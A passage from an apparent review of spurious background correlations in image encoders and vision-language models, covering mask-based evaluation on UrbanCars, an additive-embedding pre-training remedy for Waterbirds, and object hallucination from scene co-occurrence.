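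On UrbanCars, the method sometimes reached 100%, but the result depends on how it chooses the object. One of its two selection rules picks the object that best supports the correct label, which is unavailable in practice. The paper uses this rule only to measure what good masks could achieve, but even then the rule overstates their performance on a two-class task. If an image had five segments and the model guessed at random on each, at least one guess would be right 97% of the time.

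A remedy during pre-training could remove the need for masks at test time, at least for backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* starts from the observation that CLIP-type encoders represent a picture roughly as a sum:

embedding(bird on water) ≈ *v*(bird) + *v*(water)

If this held exactly, averaging the embeddings of one bird over many backgrounds would leave the bird's vector plus a constant that is the same for every bird. The paper uses synthetic images and this additive structure to train the encoder to ignore backgrounds before training it on data for a particular task. This method produced the recent Waterbirds scores above 90%. Researchers still had to choose the background as the cue to ignore, and the method wouldn't remove a watermark or an ear tag.

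Models that generate text about images can have a related problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can report an object that isn't in the picture because that object often appeared in the same kind of scene during training. Masking the scene is a poor remedy because users may ask about any part of the image, including the background.

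The evidence on current models is mostly about encoders. As earlier sections described, three encoders measured in 2026 still had a background gap, and DINOv3 could match seals by their surroundings. COVAR covers CLIP and SigLIP models up to SigLIP2. None of these results come from the large multimodal assistants released in 2026, so it is unclear whether those assistants rely on backgrounds as much.
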